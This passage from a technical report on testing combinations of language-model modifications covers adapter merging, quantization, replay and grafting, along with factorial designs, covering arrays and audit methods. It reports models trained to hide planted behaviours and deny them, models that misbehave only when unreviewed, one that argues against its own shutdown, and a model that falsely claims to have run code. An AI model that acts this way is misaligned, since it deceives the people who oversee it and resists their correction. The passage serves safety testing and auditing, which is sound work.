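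Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested two ways to prevent the loss of safety, using the same 500 safety examples in every stage. Supervised replay trains the model to give the supplied responses, which refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Distillation replay instead trains it to reproduce the original model's logits on those examples. The researchers tested neither, each alone and both, which makes a factorial design. Averaged over three of the six task orders, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests was:

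| Mistral-7B | No supervised replay | Supervised replay |
|---|---|---|
| **No distillation** | 69.6% | 1.0% |
| **Distillation** | 46.7% | 7.1% |

The interaction contrast is +29.0 points for Mistral and +33.6 points for Llama. In Mistral, distillation lowers compliance without supervised replay but raises it with supervised replay. This is probably because distillation pulls the model towards its original behaviour, and the original Mistral complied with about half of the requests. Llama's contrast is harder to interpret because supervised replay alone had already cut compliance to 1.2 percent, leaving very little compliance for distillation to remove.

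With both kinds of replay, task order made little difference to compliance, which ranged from 6.2 to 8.8 percent in Mistral and from 0.8 to 2.1 percent in Llama across all six orders. Every stage included the same safety examples, so no task could come after safety training had ended.

The drawback was more refusals of harmless requests. On a difficult set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 13.0 percent originally to an average of 61.5 percent, and it still varied from 56 to 68 percent depending on the order. Scores on the three training tasks were similar with and without replay, so checking only those scores would have missed the extra refusals.

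### Reinforcement learning before or after distillation

Order also matters for the larger stages of training. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*. In on-policy distillation, a smaller "student" model writes answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each token. Their main student was a pretrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and its teacher had 14 billion. They measured average accuracy on six mathematics tests and one science test.

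Reinforcement learning raised the student's accuracy from 18.9 to 38.5 percent. Distillation then lowered it to 28.4 percent, slightly below the 29.2 percent that distillation alone reached. When distillation came first, students reached 38.5 to 43.1 percent after reinforcement learning.

These runs don't isolate the effect of order, because the two stages used different mathematics datasets. Still, the fall from 38.5 to 28.4 percent shows that a stage that helps one model can harm a stronger one. Throughout that fall, the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. Reinforcement learning may have taught the student useful solutions to which the teacher assigned low probability, and distillation may then have made the student less likely to produce them.

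Models with similar scores can also differ in ways that appear only after the next training stage. In another comparison, Acikgoz and colleagues prepared some students with supervised fine-tuning and others with distillation. The two groups had similar accuracy before reinforcement learning, but afterwards the fine-tuned students scored 33.4 to 36.8 percent and the distilled students 38.5 to 43.1 percent. The researchers checked whether the distilled students did better because they started with more varied answers, but the groups overlapped too much in variety for that to explain the gap.

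All these results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether unwanted behaviours respond to the order of these stages in the same way.

### Does quantization bring back unlearned knowledge?

Compression can restore knowledge that a model was trained to forget, depending on the unlearning method. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to remove knowledge while preserving a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget at full precision, and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. Someone who tested only the full-precision model would have thought most of the knowledge was gone, even though it returned in the smaller copy that people might use.

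*QUAIL* (2026) explains how rounding can undo unlearning. With $N$ bits, simple quantization divides the range of the weights into steps of width

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}.$$

Suppose the weights run from −0.08 to 0.08 and unlearning changes one of them by 0.001. With 4 bits, each step is 0.01 wide, so the weight has about a 90 percent chance of rounding to the same value as before. If unlearning changes many weights by this amount, 4-bit rounding erases about 90 percent of the changes and makes the rest ten times larger. With 8 bits, each step is 0.000625 wide, so the rounded value always changes.

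Unlearning methods that preserve a model's other abilities tend to make small changes, which leaves them vulnerable to quantization. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 8-bit versions of an unlearned Llama-2-7B generally behaved much like the full-precision model, while 4-bit versions were considerably worse. Gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely, seemed to survive 4-bit quantization but badly damaged the model's general usefulness.

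Newer unlearning methods hold up better under quantization. *KUDA* (2026) unlearns by changing a model's internal representations, and its experiments showed no consistent return of the removed knowledge at 4 or 8 bits, although 4-bit quantization somewhat reduced general usefulness. RMU also works on internal representations, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues found little sign of the knowledge returning when they combined it with 4-bit AWQ. The model scored 29 percent on hazardous-knowledge questions after RMU alone and 27 percent after RMU and AWQ in the better order. Swapping the order changed the score by about 1 point with AWQ but by 18 points with GPTQ, so even a robust unlearning method needs testing with the compression method a developer plans to use.

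Another new unlearning method, from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), had mixed results after 4-bit quantization. Its models' score for reproducing unlearned news articles word for word rose by 4.7 points to 5.8, and their score on questions about those articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. On books, the word-for-word score barely changed and the question score fell by 5.4 points. The paper says its method preserves low memorisation, which fits the book results better than the 9.4-point rise for news.

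### Grafting an adapter onto a finished model

Researchers sometimes want to know how a model would behave if its early training had included certain documents. To test this faithfully, they would train the pretrained model on the documents and then repeat all its post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that produce the finished assistant). This takes a lot of compute, so they usually train the finished model on the documents instead, which reverses the order.

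Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose grafting as an alternative. They train an adapter on the pretrained model and then add its weight delta to the finished model, without repeating the post-training. The small-step formula helps show what this leaves out. If A is post-training and B is training on the documents, the three methods give:

| Method | Approximate end point |
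|---|---|
| Documents, then post-training | $\theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_A g_B$ |
| Post-training, then documents | $\theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$ |
| Grafting | $\theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B$ |

In a graft, neither stage of training responds to the weight changes made by the other. Real post-training is far too long for this approximation to be accurate, so whether a graft behaves like the faithful version has to be tested. Nutter and colleagues produced one faithful version and found that, on several tests of coherence, grafting matched it better than training the finished model on the documents did.

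Their main experiments gave Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B hidden habits, such as promoting animal welfare. Both methods made the models treat companies and people invented for the documents as real. But training the finished model also made it treat unrelated fictional things as real, a side effect the researchers call reality drift. On average, Qwen trained this way gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 percent chance of being real, compared with 18 percent for the grafted version and 3 percent for the unmodified model. Both trained versions learned from the same documents, so the difference came from the checkpoint where training started.

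Grafting sometimes installed the habit less strongly than ordinary document training did. In Llama, a judge's score for the habit averaged 74.6 out of 100 after document training and 42.5 after grafting, compared with 27.2 for the unmodified model. After both versions were trained to conceal the habit, the gap between them shrank from 32 points to 2. Some of the concealment examples still showed the habit, which may have strengthened it in the grafted model. Testing the grafted model only before this second stage would have greatly underestimated how strong the habit was afterwards.

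A graft can also fail if it comes from too early a checkpoint. *Graft organisms*, a collection of adapters for the OLMo-3 models, includes versions of the same habits trained at different checkpoints. In the 7-billion-parameter model, an adapter from the end of the first pretraining stage had essentially no effect on the finished chat model, while one trained after supervised fine-tuning worked as well as one trained directly on the chat model. These results come from single training runs, but they suggest a trade-off. Later adapters may transfer better, but Nutter and colleagues found that only those trained before post-training largely avoided the side effects.

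An adapter that produces a behaviour on one checkpoint may therefore produce little of it on another, even when both are checkpoints of the same model. Its test results apply to the checkpoint it was tested on, which may differ from both the one it was trained on and the one people use.

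## Which combinations should be tested when there are too many to test them all?

Suppose a developer has ten adapters for one model, and users can switch each one on or off. That makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, including the one with no adapters. Testing the starting model, each adapter alone and each pair means testing $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ combinations. Adding the 120 triples brings the total to 176.

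Merging existing adapters takes only arithmetic, so most of the work is generating and judging responses. Sequential training takes more computation. If order matters, the 45 pairs become 90 ordered pairs, and each needs its own second training run. All ten modifications can be trained in 3,628,800 different orders.

Ten adapters form only 45 pairs, so a tester can merge and test every pair. With 100 adapters there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Varying the strength of each adapter adds more combinations. Even ten adapters have 59,049 combinations if each can be off, at half strength or at full strength.

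### Full factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination. Box and Hunter (1961) define it for variables with two versions each, such as present and absent. For the ten adapters, this means testing all 1,024 models. The design can find any interaction, even one that needs all ten adapters, but only at the strengths and in the order tested.

Testing every combination is practical when there are few factors. In *Fractional Factorial Designs*, Rocke (2025) describes how the bearing manufacturer SKF tested three design changes in eight experiments. The standard bearing lasted 17 hours. Changing only the heat treatment of the inner ring gave 26 hours, and changing only the shape of the outer ring gave 25. Both changes together gave 85 hours, an interaction contrast of 51 hours. A new cage made almost no difference to the standard bearing, but all three changes together gave 128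 hours.

The replay experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado was a full factorial on language models. Its four cells should have differed only in the factors under study, but the model without replay initially had 936 training updates per task, while the others had 1,032. The researchers therefore trained a version with a matched number of updates. Using it raised the interaction contrast by 1.6 points in Mistral and 3.4 in Llama, so the mismatch had not created the effect.

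They ran all four cells for only three of the six task orders, and the German task never came last in those three. A better choice is a Latin square, a set of orders in which each task takes each position once. For Llama without replay, harmful compliance averages 33.5 percent over all six orders and 38.3 percent over the three they chose. The two possible Latin squares average 31.9 and 35.2 percent, both closer to the six-order average.

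For a long sequence of modifications, two training runs are enough to put every pair in both orders. With ten modifications, the first run applies all ten in one order, and the second starts again from the original model and applies them in reverse. But each pair is tested with the other eight modifications present, and these may change the result.

### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen part of the full set. Four adapters have 16 combinations. To choose half of them, write $+1$ for an adapter that is on and $-1$ for one that is off. Then take all eight settings of A, B and C, and set D by the rule $D = ABC$:

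| Adapters present | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | − | − | − | − |
| A, D | + | − | − | + |
| B, D | − | + | − | + |
| C, D | − | − | + | + |
| A, B | + | + | − | − |
| A, C | + | − | + | − |
| B, C | − | + | + | − |
| A, B, C, D | + | + | + | + |

To estimate the interaction between A and B, the tester compares the average score in the rows where $AB = +1$ with the average where $AB = -1$. But the product of all four signs is $+1$ in every row, so $AB$ always equals $CD$. The tester therefore gets one estimate for both the A–B and C–D interactions and cannot separate them. Statisticians call such effects aliases, and NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes this loss of information as a consequence of running fewer tests.

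Suppose the log-odds of an unwanted behaviour are −2 in the two models that contain both A and B, and −6 in the other six. The obvious explanation is that A and B interact, but another also fits all eight scores exactly: A and B each add 2 separately, and having just one of C and D subtracts 2. Testing a model with only A would distinguish these explanations, because the first predicts log-odds of −6 (a rate of 0.2 percent) and the second predicts −4 (1.8 percent).

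Minitab, a maker of statistical software, lists standard designs that can be used for ten adapters, including ones with 32, 64 and 128 models. The 32-model design separates the effects of single adapters from those of pairs. It cannot separate all the pair effects from one another, because there are 45 pairs and 32 scores allow only 21 estimates beyond the overall average and the ten single effects. The 64-model design still mixes some pair effects together. The 128-model design separates all 45, provided that interactions among three or more adapters are negligible.

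That proviso comes from experience with other systems. Rocke justifies it by comparing higher-order interactions to higher derivatives of a smooth function, which usually matter less when the changes are small. This comparison may not hold for adapters, because at full strength they may not be small changes, and a behaviour that switches on at a threshold is not smooth.

The 128-model design and the 56-model plan both separate every pair, but the 128-model design estimates each contrast more precisely. It uses all 128 models for each contrast, with 32 in each cell, whereas the 56-model plan uses only four models. At 100 responses per model, the 128-model design takes 12,800 responses. To estimate each contrast equally well, the 56-model plan would need 3,200 responses per model, or 179,200 in total, assuming the same noise in every model.

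But the larger design averages each pair's interaction over models that contain about four other adapters, which may weaken the interaction. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure* suggests an approach that requires less testing: starting with a design like the 32-model one and running further tests only if a mixed estimate looks important.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is cheaper still, because it doesn't try to estimate anything. It only guarantees that each setting of each pair occurs at least once. For A and B, the settings are both on, only A on, only B on, and both off. Six models are enough for ten adapters:

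| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For example, model 1 has both A and D on, models 2 and 3 have A but not D, models 4 and 6 have D but not A, and model 5 has neither.

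The other 44 pairs are quick to check because each adapter is in exactly three of the six models, no two adapters are in the same three, and any two adapters share at least one model. A shared model has both adapters on. Since the two sets of three differ, each adapter also appears in a model without the other. Together, the two adapters occupy at most five of the six models, so at least one model has neither.

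Six models are the minimum needed to cover every setting of every pair of ten adapters. These six models also combine 60 of the 120 triples, and 13 models are enough to cover every setting of every triple.

If only model 1 shows the behaviour, any of its ten pairs of adapters could be responsible. Five of them also occur in other models, where the behaviour was absent. The cause could therefore be AD, AE, BC, BE or CD, or a larger group of adapters. The array includes neither the starting model nor any adapter alone, so the tester still needs to test those to find out whether the behaviour is emergent.

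The case for covering arrays comes from studies of software faults. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls with usable records, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the failures, and none needed more than six.

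These figures include faults that a single condition triggers, so they overstate how much pair testing adds. Pair testing also missed many bugs in some systems. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, it found over 80 percent of two kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions.

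*Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues, 2023) offers the closest parallel to adapters. It examines a guide of 507 security rules for Windows 10. An administrator could apply or leave out each rule, and some rules broke other software. Twenty configurations covered every pair of rules. The team then trained decision trees on the test results to identify which rules caused the failures.

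They also found that leftovers from one configuration could make the next one fail, so they reset the machine between tests. For adapters, this means building each merge from the original weights, because adding and subtracting adapters in the previous model can accumulate rounding errors.

Stöckle and colleagues had no data on how many security rules it takes to cause a failure. They borrowed the limit of six from software testing and acknowledged that this was a strong assumption. Applying that limit to language models would be at least as speculative. A software fault typically occurs whenever its conditions hold, whatever the other settings, whereas other adapters can change how often a model shows a behaviour. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to settings with a few discrete values and to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, but adapter strengths are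 continuous and order can matter.

### Narrowing down a failing combination

Once a large combination misbehaves, a tester can look for the adapters responsible by removing some of them. Suppose the model with all ten adapters shows the behaviour, and the cause is C and H together. Halving works like this:

1. Test A to E without the rest, then F to J. The behaviour is absent both times, so it needs adapters from both halves.
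2. Keep F to J and add A and B. The behaviour is still absent. Add C instead, and it appears.
3. Keep C and add only F and G. The behaviour is absent. Replace them with H, and it appears.

This takes six merges, and other pairs can take eight. No plan based on yes-or-no results can guarantee fewer than six, because there are 45 pairs and five results can distinguish at most 32.

A simpler plan is to remove one adapter at a time from the full set. This takes ten merges, and the behaviour disappears when either C or H is missing. *Audit Before You Merge* used removal to explain why a merge of public adapters had dropped 21.7 percentage points on a mathematics test. Removing an adapter with almost no weight changes made no difference, but removing one made for an older version of the base model reduced the drop to 9.2 points.

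Shortcuts for measuring an adapter's influence without regenerating the whole output have done badly, at least for image generators. *Four Failed Experiments in LoRA Attribution* tested several on a model with three adapters. In one experiment, the true strengths were 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20, but a linear fit to the model's internal activity gave 0.73, 0.14 and 0.05. In another, removing an adapter partway through generation identified the most influential adapter only 3.75 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Only generating the whole image again without the adapter worked.

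Even actually removing an adapter can mislead when another adapter can cause the same behaviour. If one adapter trained on bad medical advice and another trained on bad financial advice both cause misalignment, removing either one may change little, so someone who removes one adapter at a time could wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. Halving the set of adapters would find at least one of them if it still caused enough misalignment without the other.

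### What crowded models can hide

Halving assumes that removing a bystander, an adapter with no part in the behaviour, doesn't affect that behaviour. Covering arrays assume that bystanders won't hide it. Merging experiments contradict both assumptions. A harmless adapter can dilute another's misalignment almost to nothing, and even an untrained adapter can weaken it. When Zhou and Rodolà made an adapter of random numbers a quarter of the mix, two models trained on bad medical advice kept only 36 and 38 percent of their broad misalignment.

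Choosing a combination to test includes choosing the strength of each adapter. Adding every adapter at full strength can damage the model. *Audit Before You Merge* did this with four adapters that had passed its checks, and accuracy fell from 70.7 to 60.3 percent on mathematics and from 62.8 to 44.5 percent on programming. Halving the strengths brought accuracy back up to 70.5 percent on mathematics and 56.1 percent on programming. But lower strengths also weaken the interactions between adapters.

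Averaging is worse for finding interactions. With $k$ adapters in an equal average, each has strength $1/k$, so a pair's interaction shrinks roughly as $1/k^2$. The tester can therefore trade the number of models against the strength of the signal:

| Adapters in each model | Models needed to bring every pair together | Interaction compared with averaging two adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 100% |
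| 3 | 17 | 44% |
| 4 | 9 | 25% |
| 5 | 6 | 16% |
| 10 | 1 | 4% |

The last column uses the small-change approximation and leaves out any further masking. It also shows how halving can mislead. If the tester averages the remaining adapters, removing one that isn't involved in a behaviour makes the others stronger, and the behaviour may appear for that reason alone. Keeping each adapter's strength fixed avoids this.

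Another borrowed shortcut, testing each adapter alone and then looking for interactions only among those that have an effect, would discard the pairs that matter most here. If seven of the ten adapters have no visible effect, the shortcut keeps only 3 of the 45 pairs. In 21 of the 42 pairs it drops, neither adapter does anything alone, as in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, where neither the documents nor the fine-tune alone produced the second trait.

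### Ranking the combinations

Testers who can't test every pair of modifications can reasonably start with those that have the highest expected harm, estimated by multiplying the number of people who will use the pair by how likely it is to misbehave and how much harm that would do.

**Joint use** is the easiest of these to estimate. A company that lets users combine adapters can count the requests for each pair. For public models, download records give a rough estimate. People download quantized models far more often than merged ones, so a tester should usually combine a popular fine-tune with quantization before trying it with an obscure adapter. Testers can use these counts to estimate how many people a bad interaction would affect, but not whether the interaction exists.

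Training documents can suggest which behaviours a fine-tune might bring out. A tester could draw a graph in which each behaviour is a point and a line joins two behaviours if some document links them. The tester would then start from the behaviour that the fine-tune teaches and follow the lines outwards. One step finds direct links, and two steps find chains, such as the one from rubber-duck explanations through discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. The path also shows which modifications to test together. If the two links in a chain come from different sets of documents, the combination to test is the original fine-tune plus training on both sets.

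The search is a proposal, but in Hahm and colleagues' experiments both direct links and chains had strong effects. Fine-tunes on similar but unlinked traits had little effect, so matching by general topic would be too crude. A real graph could become unmanageable, because if every behaviour links to 20 others, two steps can reach 400 behaviours.

A tester can use prompts to check a suspected link between two traits before fine-tuning a model. Hahm and colleagues used system prompts to tell their document-trained Qwen model to show the first trait, without mentioning the second. The second trait appeared in 56 percent of responses for Acaciawl, 47 percent for Quanquer and 45 percent for Ducky. Without the document training, the same prompts never produced it. Each check used three prompts and 300 responses, which takes much less compute than training a model for every suspected link.

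This approach needs the training documents, which people who share adapters may not publish. It also misses links that a model learned in pretraining, unless the tester can search that data too. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned their model after the document training, so their results don't show that merging two separately trained adapters would have the same effect.

**Features of the weight deltas** can be computed without documents or responses. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) measured the size, shape and direction of the deltas in adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning, and others from preference training that rewarded the worse of two responses. A classifier separated these groups perfectly on a test set of only 11 adapters. Across 24 adapters, the rank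 correlation between its score and harmful compliance was 0.72.

The classifier failed on adapters made by another method, which wrote a direction from the model's internal activity straight into the weights. These adapters damaged the model so badly that it could no longer write coherent text, yet the classifier rated them all healthier than every adapter from the bad preference training. Paul also tested only single adapters. A score for each adapter might help find risky ones, but it can't show which pairs interact.

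Measuring the overlap between two deltas may not help much in choosing which pairs to test. *Latent Merger* (2026) found that adapters fine-tuned on different documents were nearly orthogonal, so their overlaps would all be close to zero. Orthogonal deltas can still interact, as in the earlier example where one layer writes a feature and another reads it.

Size may be more useful, since an interaction grows roughly in proportion to the size of each delta. In *Audit Before You Merge*, the mathematics adapter had a size of 16.6, while the other three had sizes between 1.1 and 1.7. Other things being equal, its interactions would be about ten times as large as those among the other three, so pairs that include it should be tested first. This ranking is also a proposal, and it would miss an interaction between two small adapters whose changes happen to fit together.

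None of these rankings has a record of finding emergent combined behaviours, so a tester should reserve some tests for pairs drawn at random. The random pairs show roughly how often modifications interact, and comparing them with the top-ranked pairs shows whether those interact more often.

### A staged protocol and what it costs

One workable plan for the ten adapters uses 300 responses per model, about the number needed to show that a behaviour occurs in less than 1 percent of responses.

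| Step | Models | Responses | Tried on language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check each adapter's base model and delta size | 0 | 0 | Yes, on public adapters |
| 2. Test the starting model and each adapter alone | 11 | 3,300 | Yes |
| 3. Test the six-model covering array | 6 | 1,800 | Proposal |
| 4. Test all 45 pairs | 45 | 13,500 | Yes, for pairs of other modifications |
| 5. Test 20 triples, some ranked and some random | 20 | 6,000 | Proposal |
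| **Total** | **82** | **24,600** | |

The full factorial would take 307,200 responses at the same rate, more than twelve times as many.

The first step, as in *Audit Before You Merge*, is to check that the adapter's stated base matches the model exactly and that the total size of its delta exceeds 1.0.

The third step can give an early warning. If one of the six models shows a behaviour that was absent in step 2, the tester can go straight to the ten pairs of adapters in that model. If none of the six shows a new behaviour, step 4 is still necessary, because the other adapters in a model may have hidden one. Step 4 resembles Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests of other kinds of modification. Step 5 should favour triples that the document graph suggests and triples that the six models didn't include.

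Narrowing down each failure in a model with many adapters takes another 6 to 10 merges, or 1,800 to 3,000 responses. Removing single adapters has worked on a merged language model, while halving the set of adapters is this report's proposal. Each suspected pair then needs new responses from all four models in its table, which adds 4,000 responses at 1,000 per model.

Sequential training limits testing to fewer pairs, because each order of a pair needs its own second-stage training run. Testing ten pairs in both orders takes 20 of these runs and 6,000 responses, plus up to ten first-stage runs if nobody kept the checkpoints. With 100 adapters available for merging, testing the starting model and each adapter alone takes 30,300 responses, and testing all 4,950 pairs would take nearly 1.5 million more. Testing only 200 pairs chosen by rank and 60 chosen at random would reduce the responses needed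 for pairs to 78,000.

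## What should testers look for inside each combination?

Nobody can list every behaviour a model might show, so testers need ways to search each combination. They can ask a broad set of questions, push the model towards a behaviour with prompts or a little training, hand the search to an AI agent, or compare the models' internal activity. Costs rise roughly in that order. Researchers have validated these methods mostly on models with one planted behaviour, so nobody knows how well the methods find interactions between modifications.

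### A broad set of questions with added cues

The easiest probe to run is a fixed set of questions put to every model. Each general question should also appear in versions that carry cues from the modifications' training data, since some misalignment appears only when those cues are present. Suppose adapter A was trained on medical conversations and adapter B on Python code. A question about making money quickly then has four versions: the plain question, one asked by a doctor, one that requests the answer as a Python string, and one with both cues. The last version matters because an interaction may appear only when both adapters are active.

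The 300 responses per model in the ten-adapter plan allow only one answer to each of four versions of 75 questions. If a combination misbehaves in 20 percent of its answers to just one version of one question, a single answer will miss the problem four times out of five.

Testers can find only the behaviours that their questions happen to elicit, and a judge with a fixed list recognises only the behaviours on it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examines a method that needs no such list, in which a language model reads two models' answers to the same prompts and proposes how they differ. The method requires only query access to both models, and it was competitive with a more elaborate one that uses sparse autoencoders (networks that break internal activity into features people can often interpret). For a combination, the language model should read answers from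 all four models in the table of scores. Otherwise it may report a difference that one adapter causes by itself.

### Prompting and steering instead of fine-tuning

Before a developer fine-tunes a model, a tester can push it towards the intended behaviour and see what other behaviours appear. Hahm and colleagues tried system prompts on their document-trained models, and the prompts brought out the second trait in about half of responses on average.

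Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how often the second trait appeared. For Quanquer, the character bent on conquest, the rate was 58 percent with a prompt that gave the model an "overwhelming interest" in quantum mechanics and quantum computing, 62 percent with one that made it "deeply fascinated" by them, and 21 percent with one that called them its "strongest interest". At 21 percent, a tester who sampled ten responses would have about a 9 percent chance of seeing no sign of the second trait. Testers should therefore try several wordings before dropping a suspicion.

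Steering pushes on the model's internal activity directly. The researchers sampled answers under five prompts that asked for the first trait and five that asked for a contrasting trait, such as a preference for eagles over owls. They averaged the activity at layer $l$ over each group and subtracted:

$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{+} - \bar{h}_l^{-}.$$

They then added $\alpha v_l$ to the document-trained model's activity at that layer while it answered questions about the second trait. Across all 32 layers and a range of strengths $\alpha$, the second trait reached at most 60 percent for Acaciawl, 90 percent for Quanquer and 70 percent for Ducky. It appeared only in limited ranges of layers and strengths, so a tester who tried only one setting could easily miss it.

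Each setting had only ten responses, and the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. But luck can't explain the effect itself, because steering never brought out the second trait in the model without document training, at any layer or strength tested. A simple overlap between the two traits' directions can't explain it either, because the second trait still reached 60 to 80 percent after the researchers removed the part of $v_l$ along that trait's own direction.

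Both methods can help before a fine-tune, but neither can stand in for quantization, which has no target behaviour to prompt for. The researchers also knew what to ask because they had planted the second trait. A tester who steers a model towards liking owls has no reason to ask about its favourite tree, so they would have to ask the broad set of questions after steering.

### Fine-tuning a small share of the parameters

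A model that already has a hidden tendency may need less training to show it openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this idea into a test. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps, but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. A judge scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour, and the result is the score relative to training with no such restriction:

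$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}.$$

A high $R$ means a small part of the parameters was enough. The tester compares $R$ with the value for a control, either a model without the hidden behaviour or the same model trained on an unrelated behaviour.

To check the method, the researchers built five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, for example, and another argued against its own shutdown. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 responses each, couldn't distinguish these models from controls that always behaved well. The researchers then trained each model and its control on 450 examples, with 5 percent of the parameters free to change, and all five models showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls. For most behaviours, the gap was widest when 3 to 10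 percent of the parameters could change. Neither model learned anything when too few could change, and both learned the behaviour when too many could.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5 percent of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two.

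The training examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly, since related examples were enough to distinguish seven models with planted behaviours from their starting model. However, the researchers had chosen those seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly. Kane and colleagues don't report rates of false alarms or misses, and the method doesn't reveal which prompts trigger the behaviour.

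The method also tests only for behaviours that someone already suspects. One proposal for combinations is to choose those behaviours from links between behaviours in the training documents. The tester would train disposable copies of all four models on each suspected behaviour and check whether the copy with both modifications learns it unusually fast. Runs on the 8-billion-parameter models averaged about 18 minutes on one GPU, so testing ten behaviours on four models with three repeats would take about 35 GPU-hours for one pair of adapters.

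### Investigator agents

An AI agent can follow up on a strange answer, which a fixed list of questions can't do. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to measure how well such agents work. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was also trained not to admit it.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and sometimes had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. These are some of the results, averaged over 16 runs per model:

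| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of those three tools, without helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the target's answer. The helper, another language model, writes many varied inputs for the tool. Without the helper, the investigator used the tools too little or too timidly, and the tools made almost no difference.

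Some tools hindered the investigator. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent achieves with it.

User sampling looks especially useful for combinations because it can recover a cue. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the target wrote messages as a user, it invented users who claimed to work there, and the investigator then compared the answers the target gave to people from different laboratories. With this tool and the helper, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. Testers could add these recovered cues to their fixed questions, which would help when an adapter's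 training data is unpublished.

Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tool configurations, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. They succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

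Every AuditBench model carries two modifications, made by adding together one adapter that installs a behaviour and another that suppresses confession. The benchmark therefore shows that agents can sometimes find a behaviour that a second modification hides, but not that they can find one that neither modification produces alone. Testers could give an agent access to all four models and instruct it to find behaviours that only the combination produces, but that is also a proposal.

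### Traces in activity, outputs and weights

Comparing a model's internal activity before and after a modification can reveal what the modification taught, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the change in activity over the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts, converts the average into related words, and uses it to steer the model. When steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking filled its answers to unrelated questions with recipes.

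An agent that received these results and could ask five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91 percent of 33 model organisms. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

These traces come mainly from narrow training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the target subject weakened them substantially, and when there were as many unrelated documents as target ones, the agents could no longer reliably identify the fine-tune's aim. The traces still stood out when the comparison included all of the model's chat training as well as the narrow fine-tune. Such strong traces help a tester find the narrow fine-tune, but in a combination they may hide the trace of a broader modification.

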